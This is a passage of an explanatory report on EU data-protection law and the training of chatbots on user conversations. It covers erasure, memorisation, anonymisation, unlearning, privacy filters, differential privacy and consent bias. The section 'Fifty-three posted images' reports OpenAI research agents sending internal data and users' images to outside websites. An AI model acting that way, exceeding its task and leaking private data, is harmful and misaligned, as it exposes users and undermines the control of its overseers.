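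OpenAI exempts chats from its 30-day deadline if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account. The exception makes some practical sense because the company can't easily find Ruth's copy once it has removed the link. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify someone generally doesn't have to act on their erasure request. The right applies again if the person supplies information that identifies the data, which Ruth could do by quoting a sentence from her letter.

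The training set may hold pieces of the conversation in different forms. One example might contain the two replies about how to raise the subject with Denis, another the thumbs-down on the driving advice, and a third the corrected letter. To erase them all, the company needs a record of which examples came from which chat. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat to train future models, but says the data will remain in training runs already under way and in models it has already trained.

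Including the pair of replies in the training set slightly changes the parameters of a reward model trained in May, but the model doesn't contain the pair as a document that someone could open. In the earlier example, training on Ruth's choice raised the probability of the gentle reply from 31% to 60%. An employee who tested the pair in June might get 60%, but couldn't tell whether that came from her choice or from thousands of similar ones. To be certain, the company could delete her pair and retrain the reward model, which would usually cost far less than retraining the chat model.

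Deleting or retraining the reward model would not change the chat model, which has already learned from the reward model's scores. Ruth's choice may have made the chat model's replies a little gentler. If the company also trained the chat model to imitate the corrected letter, someone may be able to extract Denis's name and the mention of his tremor from it.

### Memorisation

A chat model writes by giving each possible next token a probability. Suppose a sentence in Ruth's letter is 20 tokens long, and someone gives the model the words before it. If the model assigns each correct token a probability of 0.5, the chance that it produces the whole sentence is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If training on the letter has raised that probability to 0.9, the chance is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Someone who tried 50 times would then almost certainly see the sentence at least once.

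A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. A news article may appear on hundreds of websites, whereas Ruth's letter exists in one conversation. The letter may still enter the training set more than once, because the log contains both the chatbot's draft and her corrected version.

The EDPB accepts that people can extract personal data from some models by reasonable means, or obtain it accidentally in ordinary use. It cites 2023 work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from language models already in public use. This shows that the risk is real, but not how likely a model is to reveal a particular private chat.

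The New York Times case may produce better figures on how often models repeat published text. In 2024 OpenAI called the repetition of news articles "a rare bug", while the News Plaintiffs allege that it is substantial and systematic. The public copy of their motion omits most of what OpenAI's own searches found. Even a reliable rate for news articles would probably overstate the risk for a letter that appears only once or twice in the training data.

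Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers worry too much about memorisation. They examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats. They consider other leaks more pressing, such as the exposure of over 370,000 Grok conversations through public links. These priorities are sensible for most users, because a stored log contains the whole conversation in readable form and nobody has to extract it from a model. But the company can delete the log when a user asks, which is harder to do with anything the model has memorised.

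### When a model counts as anonymous

The right to erasure covers personal data, so it applies to the chat model only if the model contains Ruth's personal data. A model's parameters can hold information about a person in mathematical form, just as a compressed file can hold a letter that nobody can read directly. The EDPB rejects the argument that models are always anonymous because they consist of numbers.

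A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the technology available. The test applies to every person in the data, so a model that protects people on average still fails if it readily reproduces one person's letter.

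It should also be easier to show that a reward model is anonymous if it stays inside the company, because only employees can try to extract data from it, whereas anyone can try with a published model. Filtering a chatbot's output reduces the risk that someone will extract data by asking it questions, but doesn't stop anyone who has the model's parameters from examining them directly.

Regulators can ask how the developer chose and filtered its data and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person can affect a model. They can also ask for the results of attacks on the model, including membership inference, in which a tester tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training set. Passing such tests proves only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If the developer can't document effective measures, the regulator may conclude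 that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

This test is hard for a chat model that has learned to imitate unfiltered conversations. For those conversations, it should be easier for a model trained only through a reward model's scores.

### Models trained on unlawful data

Suppose a regulator finds that the company had no legal basis for training on Ruth's conversation. The EDPB describes three situations.

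If the model still contains personal data and the same company operates it, the regulator must decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes operating it unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against the company in the balancing test.

Another organisation, such as a clinic, may have acquired the model and run it on its own computers to answer patients' questions. The clinic must make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully, and the check should be more thorough when the risks to people are greater. A clinic that ignored a regulator's published finding against the developer would have a weak defence. A clinic can seldom inspect the training data itself, but it would have a better defence if it made reasonable enquiries and the breach had not yet been discovered.

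Finally, if the developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach doesn't make that operation unlawful. New chats that people type into the model are still personal data and need their own legal basis.

This third rule could let a company keep a model it had trained unlawfully on Ruth's choices, so long as nobody could recover her data from it. But regulators can still punish the original training. Their powers include fines and, where proportionate, orders to erase part or all of the dataset or the model itself. In deciding, they may consider the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, the risk to people, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could put things right by retraining.

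An order to destroy a major chatbot over one conversation would almost certainly be disproportionate. Destroying the model would be easier to justify if the company had trained it unlawfully on millions of people's health questions and couldn't show that it no longer retains them. American model deletion orders, by contrast, can cover a model simply because a company built it with the data at issue.

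### Making a model forget

Full retraining is the most dependable way to remove Ruth's letter. The company deletes the letter from the training set and trains the model again. If it used chats only in the later stages of training, it can return to a copy of the model saved before those stages and repeat them. But if Ruth's data had also trained the reward model, the company would need to retrain that first, or its scores would carry her influence into the new chat model. The company would also have to avoid training the new model on replies from the old one, which might contain parts of the letter.

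Even so, repeating those stages for every deletion request would be impractical. Developers have therefore looked for ways to change an existing model, which they call unlearning. A simple method reverses the usual training on the unwanted text while continuing to train on other text. If L is the usual loss, −log of the probability that the model gives to a text, the company minimises

L(other text) − w · L(letter),

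where w sets how hard it pushes the letter out. The first term protects the model's other abilities, and the second rewards it for making the letter less probable. If this reduced the probability of each correct token in the earlier example from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of getting the whole sentence would fall from 12% to one in a million.

That would look like success if the test checked only for the exact sentence, but the model might still reveal the same facts in other words, for instance by completing "Denis, 74, has had a tremor since" with "April". A small w may leave the letter recoverable, while a large one can damage the model's ability to write any letter to a doctor. Further training could also bring back some of what the company had suppressed.

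After unlearning, the altered model should respond to the letter as a model retrained without it would. Unlearning has also failed if the altered model assigns the letter an unusually low probability, because that suggests the letter was once in the training set. But training a second model to check the result would eliminate most of the saving from unlearning, so a company will usually rely on partial tests.

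The EDPB is cautious about these methods. It refers to techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data and treats them as possible extra safeguards. It also suggests letting people report a model that repeats their data, along with the prompt that produced it, so the developer can reproduce the problem and choose a remedy. This would help Ruth if she saw her father's name in a reply, but it would do little for Denis because he doesn't use the chatbot.

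Filtering the output takes even less work. The company could block replies that contain Denis's full name together with his illness. It would have to store both, or a coded version of them, for as long as the filter ran, and the filter would also block an innocent reply about another man with the same name. The EU's proposed reform would accept this kind of filtering as a last resort. It may be a reasonable emergency measure, but it leaves the data in the model and depends on the filter working every time.

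On this evidence, unlearning is useful for stopping a known leak quickly, but it doesn't justify telling Ruth that the company has erased her letter. It would be more honest to promise to block the letter now, leave it out of the next training run and give a date for retiring the old model. Retraining creates its own privacy problem, though, because the company needs everyone else's conversations to train again without Ruth's. A rule that made retraining the standard remedy would therefore give developers a reason to store those conversations for longer.

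## Removing identity before training

A company would get fewer deletion requests if the chats in its training set identified nobody. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company that had truly anonymised Ruth's conversation could train on her father's symptoms without a legal basis or an Article 9 exception, and nobody could object. The legal standard for anonymity is strict because meeting it frees a company from so many duties, and removing names is rarely enough.

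### Three treatments of one conversation

Suppose that when Ruth asked about driving, she also mentioned that Denis drove the school bus in Kinsale, a small town near Cork, for thirty years. A company could treat her message in three ways before training on it.

| Treatment | What the training set contains |
|---|---|
| None | Ruth's account number. "My father Denis, 74, has had a shaking right hand since April. He drove the school bus in Kinsale for thirty years." |
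| Deleting identifiers | No account number. "My father [name], 74, has had a shaking right hand since April. He drove the school bus in Kinsale for thirty years." |
| Pseudonymisation | User 58213. "My father [person 1], 74, has had a shaking right hand since April..." A separate file links the codes to Ruth and Denis. |
| Anonymisation | "An older man has a tremor and sometimes loses his way mid-sentence. Should he still be driving?" |

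Deleting the identifiers does little to hide who Denis is. If 25 men aged 74 live in the town, probably only one of them drove the school bus, so any neighbour who read the message would recognise Denis and learn that his hand was shaking.

Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes and stores the key separately. A company that holds the key can still find Ruth's chats if she objects to training, but the data remains personal data for that company. The GDPR's definition also requires that nobody can attribute the data to a person without the key. The bus route identifies Denis without the key, so replacing identifiers with codes may not meet that definition.

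The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (draft, July 2026) set out a test for anonymity. Under the draft, a person is identifiable if someone else, by means they are reasonably likely to use, can distinguish that person from others and then treat them differently. Data counts as anonymous if it meets three criteria: nobody can isolate one individual's record, link it to other information, or infer something about a particular person from it. Data that fails any of these needs further analysis.

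Ruth's message fails all three tests as long as it mentions the bus. A reader can isolate Denis's record, link it to a local newspaper's report of his retirement, and infer that he is ill. Probable matches count too, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out.

The last version in the table would probably pass, and it keeps the symptoms that matter to the question about driving. But it loses Ruth's own words, so it can't teach a model the tone of a letter. A person or a program also has to rewrite every message, which is itself a use of Denis's health data. Participants at an EDPB event disagreed about whether anonymising data needs a separate legal basis, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

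Anonymised data can also become identifiable later. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper. A company can re-examine a stored training set as the tools improve, but it can't easily remove text from a model that has memorised it.

### When the recipient has no key

*EDPS v SRB*, the leading case on who has to be able to identify a person, began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the audit firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. They took their complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor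 (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use data.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The data may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people it came from. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments and knew who had written them. The court set aside a lower court's decision in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

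This is little help to a company that trains on its own users' chats and holds the key. Hiring a contractor to do the training doesn't change the result if the contractor acts on the company's instructions. The EDPB then judges the data from the company's position, so it stays personal for both. The result can differ for a recipient that decides for itself what to do with the data. The EDPB's example is a research institute that receives patient records from a hospital.

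A developer that bought pseudonymised chats for its own purposes would be in the institute's position, but it could not assume the same result. The records in the EDPB's example don't identify anyone by themselves, whereas the developer could identify Denis by searching online for details in Ruth's message. The seller would also have had to tell Ruth that it might pass on her chats. It couldn't argue that her thumbs-down was only information about a chatbot, because the court held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it.

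The European Commission wanted to go further and change the GDPR's definition of personal data, but national governments refused. White quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The governments' October 2026 position leaves the definition unchanged and adds an Article 25a on pseudonymisation.

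As Cornelißen describes that article, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify the person. If the third party passed the data to someone who can, that would again count as processing personal data. Processors would always remain subject to the GDPR, and the EDPB would have to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice. Like the rest of the package, the article is not yet law.

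Much of this repeats the judgment, but the rule on passing data along could matter more to AI developers. Suppose a developer buys Ruth's conversation, can't identify anyone in it, and releases a model that has memorised the sentence about the bus. If the model repeats the sentence to a user in Kinsale, a regulator could argue that the developer has passed the data to someone who can identify Denis. A careful developer would therefore test the model for memorised chats before releasing it, even if it believed the GDPR didn't apply to its training set.

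### What automatic filters miss

Developers can't edit millions of chats by hand, so they use software to find identifying details. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It labels eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone, and passwords or similar secrets. It estimates how likely each label is for each token, then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, which helps it mark a whole name instead of part of one.

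A filter's recall is the share of identifying details that it finds, and its precision is the share of the details it marks that are identifying. Users can adjust Privacy Filter to favour either. Higher recall generally means more false alarms. For instance, the filter might mistake "Parkinson's" for a surname and delete the diagnosis.

Tonic.ai, a software company that sells redaction tools, tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter on health records, call-centre transcripts and loan contracts. In *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026), the company acknowledges that the filter leads on PII-Masking-300k, a widely used benchmark of synthetic text, but argues that detecting personal details still needs real data. Tonic.ai has a commercial reason to argue this, but the point is sensible. It is also awkward for developers, because private chats may be the best data for training a filter to protect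 them.

Small error rates also add up over a conversation. Suppose a filter has 98% recall and Ruth's conversation contains ten identifying details. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter finds all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one in five such conversations would therefore keep at least one identifying detail.

OpenAI (2026) warns in Privacy Filter's model card that the filter may miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional conventions, and may do worse on languages other than English. People whose names are rare in the training data may therefore get less protection than people with common names.

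Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave much of the story in Ruth's chat. Privacy Filter might remove "Kinsale" as an address, but it has no category for an illness, a former job or a family relationship. OpenAI designed it to focus on direct identifiers and often keep other context. The company says the filter helps reduce data but doesn't guarantee anonymity, and it recommends human review for sensitive material such as medical text. The filter is a good first step for Ruth's chat, but a company that relied on it alone would still be training on personal data.

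### Fifty-three posted images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its research agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. In 53 instances, the data included images that people had put into ChatGPT. The agents posted these images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI had worked with the sites to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

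The images came from users who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) describes them as people who "had agreed" to it, but that overstates their consent because the setting is on by default. The setting's name, "Improve the model for everyone", cannot reasonably be read as permission to publish, and OpenAI itself called publishing the images an inappropriate use of the data.

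According to Constantin's *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026), OpenAI removes account details before training and then runs a version of Privacy Filter. The company said it could not link the leaked images back to accounts. Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) notes that OpenAI therefore can't warn the people concerned directly.

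That does not make the images anonymous. OpenAI would not say whether they showed real people, and three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that its anonymised data may still contain personal details. The public version of Privacy Filter reads only text, so by itself it could not blur a face or find a name printed on a photographed label. If an agent had posted a photograph like the one of Denis's prescription, a stranger might have been able to read his name even if OpenAI did not know whose account the photo came from.

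The GDPR requires a controller to tell people about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller can instead make a public announcement that informs people equally effectively. Whether the duty applied here depends on what the images showed. Millions of users could learn from the announcement only that one of their pictures might be among the 53 instances, and the Brussels Times found it unclear whether that meant 53 images.

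Deleting the link between data and accounts prevents someone who steals the training set from getting a list of users with it, and prevents employees who work with the data from looking users up. But when the content can still identify people, deleting the link doesn't make them anonymous, and the company can no longer use it to warn them. Pseudonymisation would suit such data better. A small team could hold the key linking records to accounts, separately from the researchers and their agents, and use it only to handle objections, deletions and leaks. A company that has already destroyed its key could let users submit an image to check against the leaked ones, which would work for Ruth if she still had the photograph.

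### Limiting what one person can change

Filters try to recognise private details. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training, whatever the data contains. Let M be the training method, which includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that only D contains Ruth's data. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

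P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The formula means that including Ruth's data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of users, because a method that published the complete chats of one random user out of a million would satisfy the formula with ε at 0 and δ at one in a million.

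Developers' choices of ε vary widely, and the difference between 1 and 8 is much larger than it looks. The table leaves out δ.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor, e^ε | 2.7 | 2,981 |
| An observer who thought it 50% likely that Ruth's data was included could become at most this sure | 73% | 99.97% |
| A sentence that the model would produce once in a million attempts without her data could appear at most this often | 2.7 in a million | 0.3% |

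At ε = 8, the guarantee does little to hide whether Ruth took part, but it still gives useful protection against a leak of her letter. In the earlier example of memorisation, training raised the chance of extracting a sentence from one in a million to 12%. With ε = 8, that chance would be at most 0.3%. These are worst-case limits, so a real attacker may learn much less.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Many methods protect a single message or training example. If ε is 1 per message and Ruth sends four messages, the limit for all four is ε = 4, a factor of 55. After a few hundred messages, the guarantee gives her almost no protection. Protection per user treats everything from her account as one contribution, so ε stays at 1 however many messages she sends.

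Unlike most of the other safeguards, per-user protection also covers what Ruth typed about her father, Denis, without requiring him to know about the conversation or change a setting. The protection weakens if Ruth's brother asks the same chatbot about Denis, because facts about Denis then come from two accounts, and the limit for both together is twice the limit for one.

The usual training method calculates how each user's data would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. Suppose the largest permitted change is 1 and the noise has a typical size of 10 in any direction. If 1,000 users in a batch all move the model towards clearer answers, their combined change can reach 1,000 and the noise hardly matters. If only three of them have complained about bad advice on driving with a tremor, their combined change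 is at most 3, which is too small to stand out from the noise. Larger batches and more training steps help, but they require more computing power, and each step uses up some of the privacy limit.

The loss of quality therefore falls mostly on rare lessons, which are often the reason for wanting live feedback. Overall performance also drops noticeably. Google's VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025 and trained from the start with differential privacy, performed about as well as ordinary models from several years earlier. Its privacy guarantee covered short sequences of text, not users. Fine-tuning is easier because the developer can first train on public text without noise, then apply noise only when training on private chats.

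Reward models seem particularly well suited to differentially private training. Anything a developer calculates from a differentially private model keeps the same guarantee, as long as the calculation doesn't use the private data again. A company could train a reward model privately on users' choices between replies, then use its scores to train the chat model without adding more noise. The prompts for training the chat model would have to come from elsewhere, because prompts from real chats would need their own protection.

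### Leaving the data on the phone

In federated learning, the company sends a copy of the model to each user's device, and the device trains it on local data and sends back only the resulting parameter changes, which the company combines. Google has used this for years to improve next-word suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard, and has added differential privacy because even the parameter changes can reveal something about what a person typed.

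Federated learning suits a keyboard because the keyboard's model is small and runs on the phone, so the company has no other need to see the text. The main chatbots run on company servers, so Ruth's question has to reach a server to be answered, and the company usually stores it there as part of her chat history. Federated learning could still keep some implicit feedback on her device, such as the corrections she makes to a letter after copying it into another program, but that would mean monitoring her work in places the company currently doesn't see.

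Filtering on the device is more practical for chat. A model the size of Privacy Filter could replace "Denis" with a code before the message left Ruth's browser and restore the name when the reply arrived. The chatbot can discuss his tremor without his name, but the message still has to mention the tremor. If Ruth also mentions the school bus, the company will still receive enough information to find him.

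## How much usable data each regime leaves

Rules on permission, business accounts and deletion affect how many conversations a company can use, while filtering changes what each conversation contains. The calculation below compares an opt-out regime with an opt-in one for a hypothetical chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day. All percentages are illustrative.

| Conversations remaining each day | Opt-out | Opt-in |
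|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 million | 100 million |
| On consumer accounts (70%) | 70 million | 70 million |
| Whose users allow training (80% or 10%) | 56 million | 7 million |
| With a rating (1%) | 560,000 | 70,000 |
| That pass quality and privacy filters (80%) | 448,000 | 56,000 |

If this company asks for consent first, it loses seven-eighths of its rated conversations. It still gets 56,000 a day, more than the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. In two days it would have more rated conversations than the 100,000 replies with hearts in Meta's training set.

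### Replacing the guesses

Where published figures exist, they mostly raise these totals. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Nam, Salawa and Chandra's *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports an average of 5.7 messages per conversation among 372 Google programmers using an internal coding assistant. At that rate, ChatGPT would have had about 440 million conversations a day. The programmers rated only 0.6% of the assistant's replies, but 2% of conversations included a rating, twice the share in the table.

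The opt-out rate is harder to estimate. Cursor's *Security* page says that more than 50% of users have privacy mode on, which keeps their code out of training. That figure is at least as old as May 2025, when Willison (2025) repeated it, and it doesn't measure individual choice, because Cursor turns privacy mode on by default for everyone in a team. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Of those asked about a training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in such chats, though these people had more reason than most to look for the setting.

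With those figures and the same guesses for consumer accounts and filters, opt-out leaves about 4.2 million usable rated conversations a day, and opt-in at 10% leaves about 490,000. Both totals are rough because the inputs come from very different groups of people. But even if the opt-in total were ten times too high, the company would still collect more in a day than it took to train InstructGPT's reward model.

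A low opt-out rate also depends on people not noticing the setting. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a chatbot whose privacy controls were behind the profile icon, as in ChatGPT, and nobody looked for them. When a panel displayed the controls for training and memory, eight people explored them and five used at least one. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 weekly chatbot users in Britain. Most did not know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out.

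DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports similar ignorance among nearly 2,000 American adults, 58% of whom were uncomfortable with training on their conversations. DuckDuckGo promotes its own rival chat service as private, and people who express discomfort in a survey may not bother to change a setting. If everyone who was uncomfortable opted out, the share allowing training would fall from 80% to 42%, and the hypothetical company would have 235,000 usable rated conversations a day. Making everyone aware of the setting could reduce the company's usable data by nearly half, even if the default stayed the same.

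Volunteers can make up for some of the loss by giving more feedback. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked participants to comment on each analysis they completed with an AI agent, and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations. If a chatbot's volunteers responded at the same rate, the company could get its 56,000 usable rated conversations from about 81,000 conversations a day instead of 7 million. Members of the public would probably respond less often, but the company could reach the same total at a much lower response rate with a larger panel.

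### When volume does run short

An opt-in law would burden a new company more than OpenAI, because small developers have less data to spare. A chatbot with 100,000 conversations a day would get 448 usable rated ones daily under opt-out and 56 under opt-in. Collecting 33,000 would take about ten weeks under opt-out and more than 19 months under opt-in.

Even a large company may collect too little data on rare subjects. Suppose one rated conversation in 100,000 is about whether somebody with a tremor should drive. The company in the table would collect four or five such conversations a day under opt-out, and about one every two days under opt-in. Over six months, it would collect roughly 800 under opt-out and 100 under opt-in. A hundred complaints like Ruth's may be enough to reveal the fault, and the company could then pay doctors to write better answers. But a hundred are probably too few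 for training with differential privacy, which adds noise that hides rare patterns.

A company with too few ratings can also look for feedback in the messages its volunteers type. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the programmers' messages and detected satisfaction or frustration in about 8% of them, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases they checked. Implicit feedback from people who have agreed to training could therefore supply more signals than adding ratings from people who haven't.

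### How volunteers can mislead

Even a very large collection of chats can give the wrong answer if the people who allow training want different things from those who don't. Let q be the share of users who allow it, μ_in their average preference, and μ_out the average preference of everyone else. The average for all users is

μ_all = q·μ_in + (1 − q)·μ_out.

Consent bias is the difference between what the company measures, μ_in, and what it wants to know, μ_all. Subtracting one from the other gives

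bias = μ_in − μ_all = (1 − q)(μ_in − μ_out).

The bias is therefore the share of people missing, multiplied by how much they differ from the people who remain.

Suppose 54% of all users prefer short replies. Under an opt-out rule, 80% of users take part and 60% of those prefer short replies, so the bias is 6 percentage points. Under an opt-in rule, 10% take part and 75% of those prefer short replies, so the bias is 21 points. The gap between participants and non-participants is larger under opt-out (60% against 30%) than under opt-in (75% against about 52%), but the bias is smaller because only 20% of users are missing, compared with 90% under opt-in.

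More data from the same volunteers wouldn't help. With 56,000 of them, random error in the 75% figure is less than half a percentage point either way, so the company would be very confident of a number that was 21 points too high. A random sample of 1,000 users would usually be within about three points of the true figure.

The error would carry over into the reward model. The formula that turns preferences into scores converts a 54% preference for short replies into a lead of 0.16 over long ones, and a 75% preference into a lead of 1.10. The reward model would therefore favour brevity almost seven times as strongly as it should.

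Ratings create a similar bias under either rule, because most people who allow training never rate anything. If 1% do, 1 − q is 0.99, and the bias is almost the whole difference between people who rate and people who don't. Jin and colleagues note that satisfied users often just end the conversation. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. So even if most users leave an opt-out setting alone, that doesn't show that the ratings represent them.

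### What happened when hospitals asked

No chatbot company has published a comparison of opt-in and opt-out users, but medical researchers have compared the two rules for patients' records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that sought permission to reuse such records. Only one assigned people to the two rules at random. In that study, researchers wrote to 1,129 Australian mothers about linking their babies' vaccination records to hospital data. Participation was 21.3% among mothers who had to reply to take part and 95.6% among those who were included unless they replied to refuse. The default therefore determined whether about three-quarters of the mothers took part.

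Across the 13 studies that used only an opt-in rule, 84% of people agreed, although rates ranged from 18.6% to 99%. Two large American studies account for two-thirds of the people in that average. In one, parents heard the consent question at the end of a telephone interview, and in the other, it was on a hospital registration form.

How researchers asked made a large difference. About 90% of people agreed when asked during registration or intake, 86% when asked in conversation, and 57% when asked by post. People were also more likely to give broad permission for future research (90%) than permission for a single study (79%). But all eight studies that asked by post sought permission for a single study, so the method of asking may explain much of that gap.

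People have to deal with a chatbot's sign-up question before they can continue, so it resembles a hospital registration form more than a letter. The illustrative opt-in rate of 10% is also lower than any rate in the review. The company in the table would have 119,000 usable rated conversations a day at the Australian mothers' rate of 21.3%, and 470,000 at 84%, which is slightly more than under its assumed opt-out rule.

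Those higher rates probably wouldn't transfer to a chatbot. The requests were for medical research and often came from a hospital or a doctor. Most of the studies also involved people with a particular condition, who may have been more willing to help research into it. Chatbot users would be letting a company profit from conversations they haven't had yet. The effect of the default should transfer better, because it depends on people not acting, and many chatbot users don't know they have a choice.

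The reviewed studies also show that consent can distort a sample. Among the Australian mothers asked to opt in, university graduates were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. Under the opt-out rule, neither education nor income made a significant difference. In two other studies, people who refused were in poorer health.

One of those was a breast cancer registry in New Zealand, where nearly 90% of patients with invasive cancer agreed to take part. Among those who didn't, 13% had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 3% of those who did. Some of the missing patients may never have received the form. The formula gives a bias of

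(1 − 0.896)(3 − 13) = −1.0 percentage point.

The true share was about 4%. A registry limited to consenting patients would miss about a third of the people whose cancer had spread. If people with serious illnesses were similarly reluctant to share their chats, a chatbot could learn least from the users who most need good medical answers.

The direction of consent bias can differ between settings. One study found older mothers more likely to opt in, while two others found older patients less likely to agree. Health research therefore gives a chatbot company good reason to expect consent bias, but the company would have to measure for itself whether its volunteers prefer short replies.

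### Correcting the sample

If a company knows how its volunteers differ from its users, it can reweight their feedback. Each group gets a weight equal to its share of all users divided by its share of volunteers.

Suppose 40% of users mostly ask quick questions, and 90% of those prefer short replies. The other 60% want longer help, and only 30% of them prefer short replies. Together they produce the 54% in the example. If people with quick questions make up 75% of volunteers, the company measures 75%. It can correct this by giving them a weight of 0.4 / 0.75 = 0.53 and the others a weight of 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4. The result is

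0.75 × 0.53 × 90% + 0.25 × 2.4 × 30% = 54%.

The correction reduces precision somewhat, because a minority of volunteers now counts for more than half of the result. The 56,000 conversations would give about as much precision as 34,000 from a representative sample, which is still plenty.

But the weights work only if the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group. If people who want longer help volunteer mainly because they are impatient with long replies, giving those volunteers more weight won't recover the views of the others. The company also has to know how common each group is among people who refused. It could find out by sorting their chats by subject, but that would be another use of their data that they may object to. The company could instead ask a random sample of users a short survey question about reply length, though some would ignore it.

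OpenAI's published statistics on ChatGPT use leave out users who opted out of training, users who reported being under 18, and deleted content, according to its notes on an earlier version of the statistics. Weighting logs from consenting users to match these statistics would therefore not correct for the absence of users who opted out.

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is completely absent, because there is no feedback from that group to weight. Business users are the main example. If they make up 30% of all users, and 54% of consumers prefer short replies, the share of all users who prefer them could be anywhere from 38%, if no business users do, to 68%, if all business users do. A larger consumer sample wouldn't narrow that range.

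A company could use consumers who chat about work as a stand-in for business users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use on consumer accounts, which still leaves a great many work messages. Work use was also more common among educated people in well-paid professions. But a freelance lawyer with a personal account may have different needs from a lawyer whose firm has connected the chatbot to its files. OpenAI warns on its *Signals individual data* page that its consumer sample probably under-represents business and technical use. Paid professionals and partner programmes are a better source because they supply at least some feedback from business users.

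### Logs that expire before training

A company may also lose data it had permission to use by deleting logs before it trains on them. If it keeps logs for 30 days and trains every 180 days, each training run can use only the logs from the last sixth of that period. For the company in the table, that leaves 13.4 million of 80.6 million rated conversations under opt-out, and 1.7 million under opt-in.

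Those are still large numbers, so the greater loss is in the range of topics. A run that starts on 1 September would include holiday planning from August but nothing from the exam season. Keeping logs for 180 days would capture both. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users allow it to train on them, which would cover about ten such runs.

The company could also update a reward model every month and then delete the logs. The chat model's next training run could use scores that reflect all six months of feedback, although the older feedback would be about an earlier version's replies. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on reactions to an earlier model makes progress harder and makes a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it helps.

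Continuous training is largely compatible with short retention periods. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and programmers currently react within an hour of a suggested edit. On that schedule, a company could delete most logs after a day or two and lose little usable data. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait for feedback to grow as agents take on longer tasks, so companies would have to keep the logs at least until the user returned.

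Fast training also leaves people less time to change their minds. If Ruth rated the driving advice in the evening and opted out the next morning, a model might already have learned from her conversation. When someone deletes their account, Cursor promises to remove their data within 30 days and leave it out of future models, but it does not immediately retrain existing ones. If each model is built on the previous one, her rating could continue to affect new versions long after the log was deleted.

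The table below compares the regimes, using the illustrative company's numbers. The two rows on retention can apply under either permission rule.

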